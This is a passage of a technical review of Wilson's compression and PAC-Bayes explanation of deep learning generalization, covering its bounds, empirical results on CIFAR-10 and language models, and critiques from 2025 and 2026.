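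Wilson answers two common objections to the theorem. One is that a network's weights are continuous, so its hypotheses aren't countable. But computers store weights with finite precision, so there are only finitely many settings. The other is that the prior might be wrong. The theorem doesn't require the prior to be correct or to match the network's preferences, and a bad choice only makes the bound looser.

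### From file size to a bound

To get a number from the theorem, Wilson uses the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K(h)}$. Here $K(h)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, but any file from which a computer can reconstruct the network gives an upper limit on it, and overestimating $K$ only loosens the bound. For a compressed file of $C$ bits,

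$$\log\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C\log 2 + 2\log C.$$

The small second term accounts for the bits that mark where the file ends. The architecture and the script that loads the network don't count towards $C$, because they don't depend on the data and can be part of the prior.

Suppose we have 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, an error between 0 and 1, and a confidence of 95% ($\delta = 0.05$). If we ignore the small term, the bound for a 1,000-bit file is the training error plus $\sqrt{\log(20 \times 2^{1{,}000})/100{,}000} \approx 0.08$.

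| Hypothesis | Bits | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| Very small compressed file | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Larger compressed file | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Memorized random labels, ten classes | 166,000 | 1.07 |
| One million uncompressed 32-bit parameters | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |

For an uncompressed network, the bound is no more useful than the VC bound. The added term falls below 1 only if the file storing the network is smaller than about 18 kilobytes, and a million 32-bit parameters take up 4 megabytes, so the network must be heavily compressed. Wilson argues that the choice of programming language hardly matters, because translating between two languages adds kilobytes at most and datasets can be terabytes in size. On CIFAR-10, however, a single kilobyte would add about 0.24 to the bound.

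Random labels take many bits to encode because they can't be compressed. With ten classes, each label takes about 3.3 bits, and no compression method can save 11 bits or more on even one in a thousand random labellings, because there are too few short files. A network that fits such labels perfectly also describes them, so its file can't be much shorter either. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give this argument in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* and show that real labels can be compressed. They encoded the true CIFAR-10 training labels in 8.6 kilobytes, including the network used to predict them, compared with 20.3 kilobytes for the raw labels.

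Whether a small file with low training error exists depends on the data; the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The *no free lunch theorems* state that, averaged over all possible datasets, no learning algorithm does better than any other. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. They argue that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks favour solutions of the same kind. Wilson's explanation depends on both claims being true.

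### What PAC-Bayes adds

A *PAC-Bayes bound* covers a distribution $Q$ over hypotheses instead of a single one. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In David McAllester's version from 1999,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat{R}(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log\frac{n}{\delta} + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The *KL divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 hypotheses, so specifying one takes 10 bits. If 256 of them fit the data equally well and $Q$ gives those equal weight, the divergence is only 2 bits. Spreading $Q$ over a wide range of good weights therefore gives a lower divergence than concentrating it on one exact setting, much as a wide range has a larger Occam factor in the Bayesian account.

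Wilson argues that these bounds can apply to a single network, in reply to critics who sometimes object that they only apply to networks with randomly drawn weights. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network $h$, the divergence becomes $\log 1/P(h)$, and the result is almost the same as the countable hypothesis bound.

### The bounds computed so far

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, produced the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of examples. They adjusted $Q$ to make the PAC-Bayes bound as low as possible. On a two-class version of MNIST, they bounded the error rate at 16.1%. This bound applies to networks drawn at random from $Q$, not to the trained network.

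A year later, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard compression methods to obtain an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing has an error rate of 99.9%. They described their bounds as "far from tight".

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further. They started from random weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short list of numbers $w$, which a fixed random matrix $P$ expanded into a full set of weights:

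$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw.$$

A random seed reproduces $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the file needs to hold only $w$. For CIFAR-10, $w$ had 3,500 entries. They rounded each entry to one of seven values and used shorter codes for the more common ones, which reduced the file to about 1.2 kilobytes. The resulting bound was 58.2%. By the simple formula above, a file of that size adds about 26 points to the bound, so more than half of the 58.2% must come from the compressed network's errors on its own training data. With random labels, the bound was 100% for every length of $w$ they tried, so it passes the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, which VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail.

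Wilson instead quotes 16.6% for CIFAR-10, from the same paper, as evidence that these bounds can be "surprisingly tight". To get this figure, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the training data, centred the prior on that network and computed the bound on the remaining 10,000 pictures. The best bound came from leaving the network unchanged, so the figure amounts to a test on held-out pictures, although it does cover an uncompressed network. Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 1.2 percentage points to an error rate measured on 10,000 fresh examples, regardless of why the network is accurate. Lotfi and colleagues wrote that a bound of this kind is "no explanation for generalization at all". The 58.2% figure is much better evidence for Wilson's argument, even though it is a much weaker guarantee.

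The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models because their usual loss has no upper limit. The models predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct one. To bound it, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mixed the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the vocabulary. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least roughly one in 500,000, so the loss can't exceed about 19 bits.

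They treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained a heavily compressed version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The upper bound on its loss was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing. For GPT-2 trained normally, the bound was a vacuous 70.76, although its measured loss on new text was 4.35. The compressed version scored 10.53 on new text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

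*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents, which gave far more examples. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the paper replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows for this. It could then bound the error of Meta's LLaMA2 models without special training, after rounding each weight to about 2 bits. The guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers new continuations of the contexts in the dataset but not new contexts.

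Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the token bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies. Their bounds also apply to the logarithmic loss of models with smoothed predictions, here with weights rounded to 4 bits.

| Source | Data and loss | What the bound covers | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Two-class MNIST, error rate | Networks drawn from $Q$ | 16.1% | 50% |
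| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet, error rate | Compressed network | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10, error rate | Compressed network | 58.2% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10, error rate | Network trained on 80% of the data | 16.6% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Web text, bits per token | Compressed GPT-2, smoothed | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Web text and other sources, bits per token | LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight, smoothed | 4.28 | 14.97 |

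Wilson rejects the complaint that these bounds only describe unrealistic, compressed models. He says that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newest language model bounds are not compression bounds. The GPT-2 figures are an exception to his claim about performance. His claim about the newest bounds is true only if "compression" means representing the weights in fewer dimensions, since those bounds still depend on rounding. But they do cover models that write good text, which is an advance on 2023.

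### Whether larger models compress better

Wilson argues that adding parameters makes a model more flexible and also strengthens its preference for compressible solutions. He claims that larger models take up less total memory after training than smaller ones. If a network's file instead grew in proportion to its parameters, these bounds would favour small networks and leave the success of large ones unexplained.

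Wilson's evidence includes two findings about larger models. Maddox and colleagues found that wider networks have lower effective dimensionality, and Goldblum and colleagues found that larger language models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity. The second finding suggests a stronger preference for simple patterns, but it concerns the models' output, and a model that produces simple sequences can still take a very large file to store.

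Experiments that measure compression directly give mixed results. Wilson cites the 2022, 2023 and 2024 papers by Lotfi and colleagues as showing that bounds can tighten as parameters are added. But in the 2022 paper, the compressed file grew slowly as the network widened, and the best bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than examples. Lotfi and colleagues listed this preference for smaller models as a limitation.

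The 2023 paper offers some support, since four GPT-2 variants with 354 to 849 million parameters all had better bounds than the 124-million version (11.95 to 12.10 bits per token against 12.12). The improvement was tiny and didn't increase steadily with size, and two of the four did worse than the smallest model on the error rate for the single most likely token. The researchers had tuned the smallest model most thoroughly, so the larger ones might have more room to improve.

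In the 2024 paper, the bounds loosened with size within each of the families below, although the larger LLaMA2 models fitted the text better.

| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 |

These experiments don't support the general claim that larger trained models need less memory. Finzi and colleagues did find bounds that improve with scale, but in their case the training data grew in proportion to the model, as happens when developers divide a computing budget efficiently between the two. With 20 tokens per parameter and 4 bits per weight, the model's file contains 0.2 bits per training token at every model size. Although larger models have bigger files, the bound improves because their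 losses vary less and rounding their weights reduces their accuracy less.

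## Replies of 2025 and 2026: do the bounds explain generalization?

Critics have mostly accepted the theorems and questioned how much they explain. Three papers from 2026 cite Wilson's 2025 paper, but only one, by three philosophers, examines it at any length. Other work criticizes the bounds he relies on or proposes a different kind of theory, without addressing him.

### Whether simplicity explains anything

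The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that explanations like Wilson's have a gap. Classical theory proves that training error and true error stay close if the hypothesis space has low capacity. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training picks, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity. Without such a theorem, preferring functions with a low norm or a short description is a substantive assumption about which functions are good, and calling those functions "simple" makes the assumption look like a routine use of Occam's razor.

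They add that an individual function has no fixed degree of simplicity, because a change of encoding can make a short description long. Counting parameters doesn't help either, since the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter but infinite VC dimension. A small collection of very complicated functions has low capacity, and the classical guarantee applies to it just as well as to an equally small collection of simple functions.

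The countable hypothesis bound seems to be the missing theorem, since it limits separately how far each hypothesis's true error can exceed its training error. In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that bounds of this type, the 2022 compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, apply to individual models and are non-vacuous. But these bounds depend on a prior, and they are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under that prior, which is itself an assumption about the data.

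The theorem gives some support to both sides. It holds for any prior, even one that doesn't favour simple functions. Suppose someone downloads a network with a million uncompressed parameters before seeing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and gives it a prior weight of 1/2. The bound is then the network's training error plus 0.6 percentage points, although its file is 4 megabytes long. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior weight, not on a short description. Short files get a good bound because there are few of them (fewer than $2^k$ are shorter than $k$ bits), so the argument is quite close to the classical one about small hypothesis spaces.

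The gap is narrower than the philosophers suggest, however. If a trained network can be stored in a small file and has low training error, its true error is probably low, and this conclusion doesn't assume that the world is simple. That assumption is needed to explain why training finds such networks. Classical theory has the same limitation, because a low-capacity hypothesis space may not contain a function that fits the data.

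Wilson fills the gap by claiming that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues want a reason to believe such claims. They discuss several possible reasons without endorsing any: the world might be simple, people might collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or each field might have its own kind of structure. For the last possibility, they cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that standard networks' preference for simplicity suits image classification but not tabular data. This finding counts against Wilson's view that even convolutional networks have a helpful bias for tabular data.

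In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite Wilson for the idea of a soft preference. They argue that combining such a preference with a very flexible space ensures that some function will fit the data, but prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the problem. In their example, which uses arithmetic modulo 19 (numbers wrap round to 0 after 18), an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The functions $x$ and $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ both fit, but at $x = 0$ the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. Past experience can't justify a choice either, because relying on it assumes that new problems resemble old ones.

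Their remedy is a version of the Solomonoff prior that Wilson also uses. They measure the length of a program given all the information the learner already has, and prove that another method can predict better than an ideal learner using this prior only to the extent that the method's code contains extra information about the data. This gives the choice of programming language a justification that Wilson's version lacks. But no computer can run the ideal learner, and they describe the evidence that current AI systems approximate it as preliminary.

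### Which bounds fail

The best-known argument against generalization bounds is older than Wilson's paper. After the 2016 experiment, researchers tried bounds that depend on the trained weights, for example on their norms. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that several of these bounds grew as the training set grew, while the test error fell. They also constructed cases in which uniform convergence provably fails.

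In one of these cases, each input has a signal, which determines its label, and a very large number of coordinates filled with random noise. A linear classifier trained for one step picks up the signal along with a trace of the noise in every training example. On a new example the traces nearly cancel out, so the classifier is accurate. If the noise in every training example is reversed and the signals are left alone, the traces all count against the same classifier, and it gets every example in the reversed dataset wrong. That dataset was just as likely as the original. A bound that covers all learned classifiers on nearly all datasets must therefore allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between a classifier's error on a dataset and its error on new examples.

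Nagarajan and Kolter found that PAC-Bayes bounds were also nearly vacuous in their examples. The countable hypothesis bound has the same problem. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so the allowance for this classifier must be just as large. But the classifier in the example stores noise from its training data. A compressed network that leaves out such details can have a useful bound, as the 58.2% result on CIFAR-10 shows.

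Lawrence Chan followed *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (April 2026) with a post that presented the 2019 result as the end of this line of research. One reader who disagreed pointed out that a standard 2014 textbook, which Wilson also cites, already covered PAC-Bayes and other methods that the 2016 experiment doesn't affect. Another recommended Wilson's paper as convincing. Neither comment answers the 2019 result. Chan soon softened his view of the field in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, but he still considers both results damning for "the older PAC-Bayes / uniform-convergence approaches", which may not include the compression bounds.

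The essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* raises a different objection. Unlike a scientific explanation, a bound is a mathematical truth that no experiment can refute. Wilson's partial answer is to compute the bounds for real networks and see how much of their behaviour the bounds account for.

In *Position*, the Oxford physicists Zhang and Louis (2025) ran tests of this kind on many proposed measures of generalization. They made small changes to training that barely affected a network's test error, and found that many of the measures did not stay stable. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing, switching to another common optimizer shrank one measure, based on the size of the weights, by a factor of about a million. Cutting the new optimizer's learning rate to a tenth brought the measure back up.

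Zhang and Louis's criticism of the 2022 bounds matters more for Wilson, although they don't direct it at his paper. They found that the compressed network's training error, which the bound includes, was large and rose towards the test error as they added data. The bound's measure of complexity hardly changed with the amount of data, for either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They suspect that the bound reflects the quality of the compression method more than the reason the original network generalizes.

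The constant complexity is less damaging than it sounds. The method fixes in advance how many numbers the file holds, and a file of constant size adds less to the bound as the data grow. The point about training error is harder to answer, because the guarantee covers only the compressed network, which, unlike the original, doesn't fit its training data perfectly.

One PAC-Bayes bound did well in the tests, ranking three datasets correctly by difficulty and rising steadily as the researchers corrupted more labels. The bound uses the marginal likelihood, which here is the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training labels. Its success supports the connection Wilson and Izmailov drew in 2020 between marginal likelihood and generalization. However, Louis helped develop the bound. Its calculation also relies on a Gaussian process, so the bound can't reflect the effects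 of the optimizer or of the features a network learns.

### The cost of storing noise

Wilson writes that his bounds also describe models that fit a mixture of real patterns and noise, as the networks of 2016 did when some of their labels were wrong. The following calculation, which is not his, suggests that they do so only weakly. Pick 20% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels at random and change each to one of the nine other classes. The number of possible results is

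$$\binom{50{,}000}{10{,}000} \times 9^{10{,}000} \approx 2^{68{,}000}.$$

A network that fits all the labels exactly fits only one of these results, so it has to encode about 68,000 bits of noise. No choice of prior gets round this. If we fix the prior before altering the labels, the networks that fit the actual result will almost certainly have a combined weight of no more than about $2^{-68{,}000}$. With a training error of zero and 95% confidence, the countable hypothesis bound is then at least

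$$\sqrt{\frac{68{,}000\log 2 + \log 20}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.69.$$

So the bound can't certify an error rate below about 69%, however well the network classifies new pictures. McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound gives the same figure. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact probability of making no mistakes on 50,000 examples lowers it to about 61%. These figures are below the 90% error rate of guessing. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, no model can have a lower error rate than the noise in the data allows, which here is 20%. That leaves a range from 20% to about 61% that even the lowest of these bounds can't narrow.

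A network that did not fit the noise would get a better bound. If its file were 10,000 bits long and it predicted all the unaltered labels correctly, its training error would be 20% and its bound about 46%. Anyone who chose the network with the better bound would reject the one that fits the noise.

Sterkenburg and colleagues identify Wilson's bound as a form of *structural risk minimization*, a classical method that gives up some fit to the training data in return for lower complexity, and ask whether it is simply a case of regularization. Wilson partly addresses this in his paper, where he says that people normally use structural risk minimization to keep the VC dimension down, whereas he recommends models of any flexibility. The purposes do differ, but that doesn't change which network the bound favours when labels are noisy. The bounds explain much better why a network that could have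 fitted noise does well on clean labels than why a network that did fit noise still works.

### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

The bounds apply to a trained network no matter how training found it. Wilson argues that training finds compressible networks because, among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more of the parameter space than those that don't, and their share increases as the network grows. In his view, an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to find one that generalizes poorly. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gave an earlier version of this argument, which assumed that training samples almost uniformly from the settings with no training error.

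The rival view is that the optimizer selects the solution. The usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Theorists have proved that, for particular kinds of loss, gradient methods favour solutions that have small norms, have wide margins between classes, or lie in flat regions of the loss.

Wilson cites two experiments against this view. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues trained large image networks by computing each update from the whole dataset, and these networks did nearly as well as those trained on random batches. This shows that the randomness isn't essential, but gradient descent on the whole dataset is still biased toward certain solutions, such as those with small norms in linear models. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues used no gradients and instead drew weights at random until they found a setting with a low training loss.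 The resulting networks generalized about as well as ordinarily trained ones. This result is stronger evidence for the volume argument, though the "guess and check" method is far too slow for the large networks whose success most needs explaining.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a theorem about an idealized version of guess and check. They consider a network with $D$ layers of $W$ units each, and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network with $d$ layers of $w$ units can reproduce the true rule, then with high probability the large network's error rate is at most about

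$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$, $w = 10$ and $d = 2$, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has more than nine million weights.

The proof builds many copies of the small network inside the large one. Some units of the large network reproduce the small network, with weights close to the originals. Strongly negative biases keep the outputs of the remaining units at zero, so the weights on their outgoing connections have no effect and can take any value. A huge volume of the large network's weight settings therefore behaves almost identically to the small network. With enough training examples, this volume is much larger than that of the settings that also fit the training data but generalize badly.

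The theorem is good support for the claim that a network can generalize without help from the optimizer. It doesn't support Wilson's further claim that size strengthens the preference for simplicity, because the guarantee gets worse, though only modestly, as $W$ and $D$ increase. The guarantee is weaker still for noisy data. If a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error rate is around $W\epsilon$, which for a network 1,000 units wide is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

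Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that nobody trains networks by drawing them uniformly. People still dispute how closely real training resembles such a draw. One reader of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* described stochastic gradient descent as a rough form of random sampling that favours large volumes. Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* objected to similar reasoning. They argued that results about Bayesian sampling don't automatically carry over to gradient descent, and that training could strongly favour some functions without favouring good ones.

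### What Wilson leaves unexplained

Wilson gives his own list of what sets neural networks apart, starting with *representation learning*. Most models take fixed features of the input and learn only how to weight them. A neural network also learns the features:

$$f(x) = w^\top \phi(x, v),$$

where training sets both the weights $w$ and the parameters $v$ that shape the features $\phi$. In effect, the network learns which inputs to treat as similar. Suppose the task is to judge the angle of a face in a photograph. If there are many examples at 59 and 61 degrees, comparing pixels is good enough to recognize 60 degrees. A network can do it after seeing only distant angles. Other models can learn features too, but neural networks are unusually efficient at it with complex inputs, and Wilson says the reason is not entirely clear. The Gaussian process that reproduced part of the 2016 experiment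 used a fixed measure of similarity, so it can't help here.

He also lists *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. Language models trained only to continue text can forecast time series about as well as some models built for that purpose. Wilson connects this range of abilities to a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, but considers its extent unprecedented. He includes *mode connectivity* as well. Networks trained from different starting points arrive at different weights, but simple curves connect these solutions with almost no training loss along the way. Researchers had expected high loss everywhere between them. The networks along a curve still make different predictions on new data.

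Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions. The measured file sizes and bounds gave mixed results, so researchers also need to establish how general the effect is.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict how training unfolds, what features a network learns and how well it performs. They value accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees for the worst case. A successful mechanics would predict a network's error rate, whereas Wilson's approach gives an upper bound on it. A bound of 58%, for example, is consistent with a true error rate of 5% or 50%. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the limits of infinite width and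 depth, and regular laws relating performance to scale.

Chan was initially sceptical of the paper's stronger claims. He later gave this research more credit, largely because work on infinite networks had produced a method for choosing training settings on a small network and reusing them on a larger one. But he doesn't think that work addresses the puzzles of 2016 and 2019, so for now it complements Wilson's explanation rather than replacing it.

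All the bounds in this dispute also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. They give no guarantee for a network trained on daytime photographs and then used on photographs taken at night. Writers on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, use this limit to distinguish generalization to new data from the same source from generalization to data from other sources, since the word "generalization" can refer to both. One exchange there concerned *singular learning theory*, which studies how the geometry of parameter space affects Bayesian learning. A defender of the theory called its account of same-source generalization "essentially complete" in the Bayesian setting, but had not yet published anything on data from other sources.
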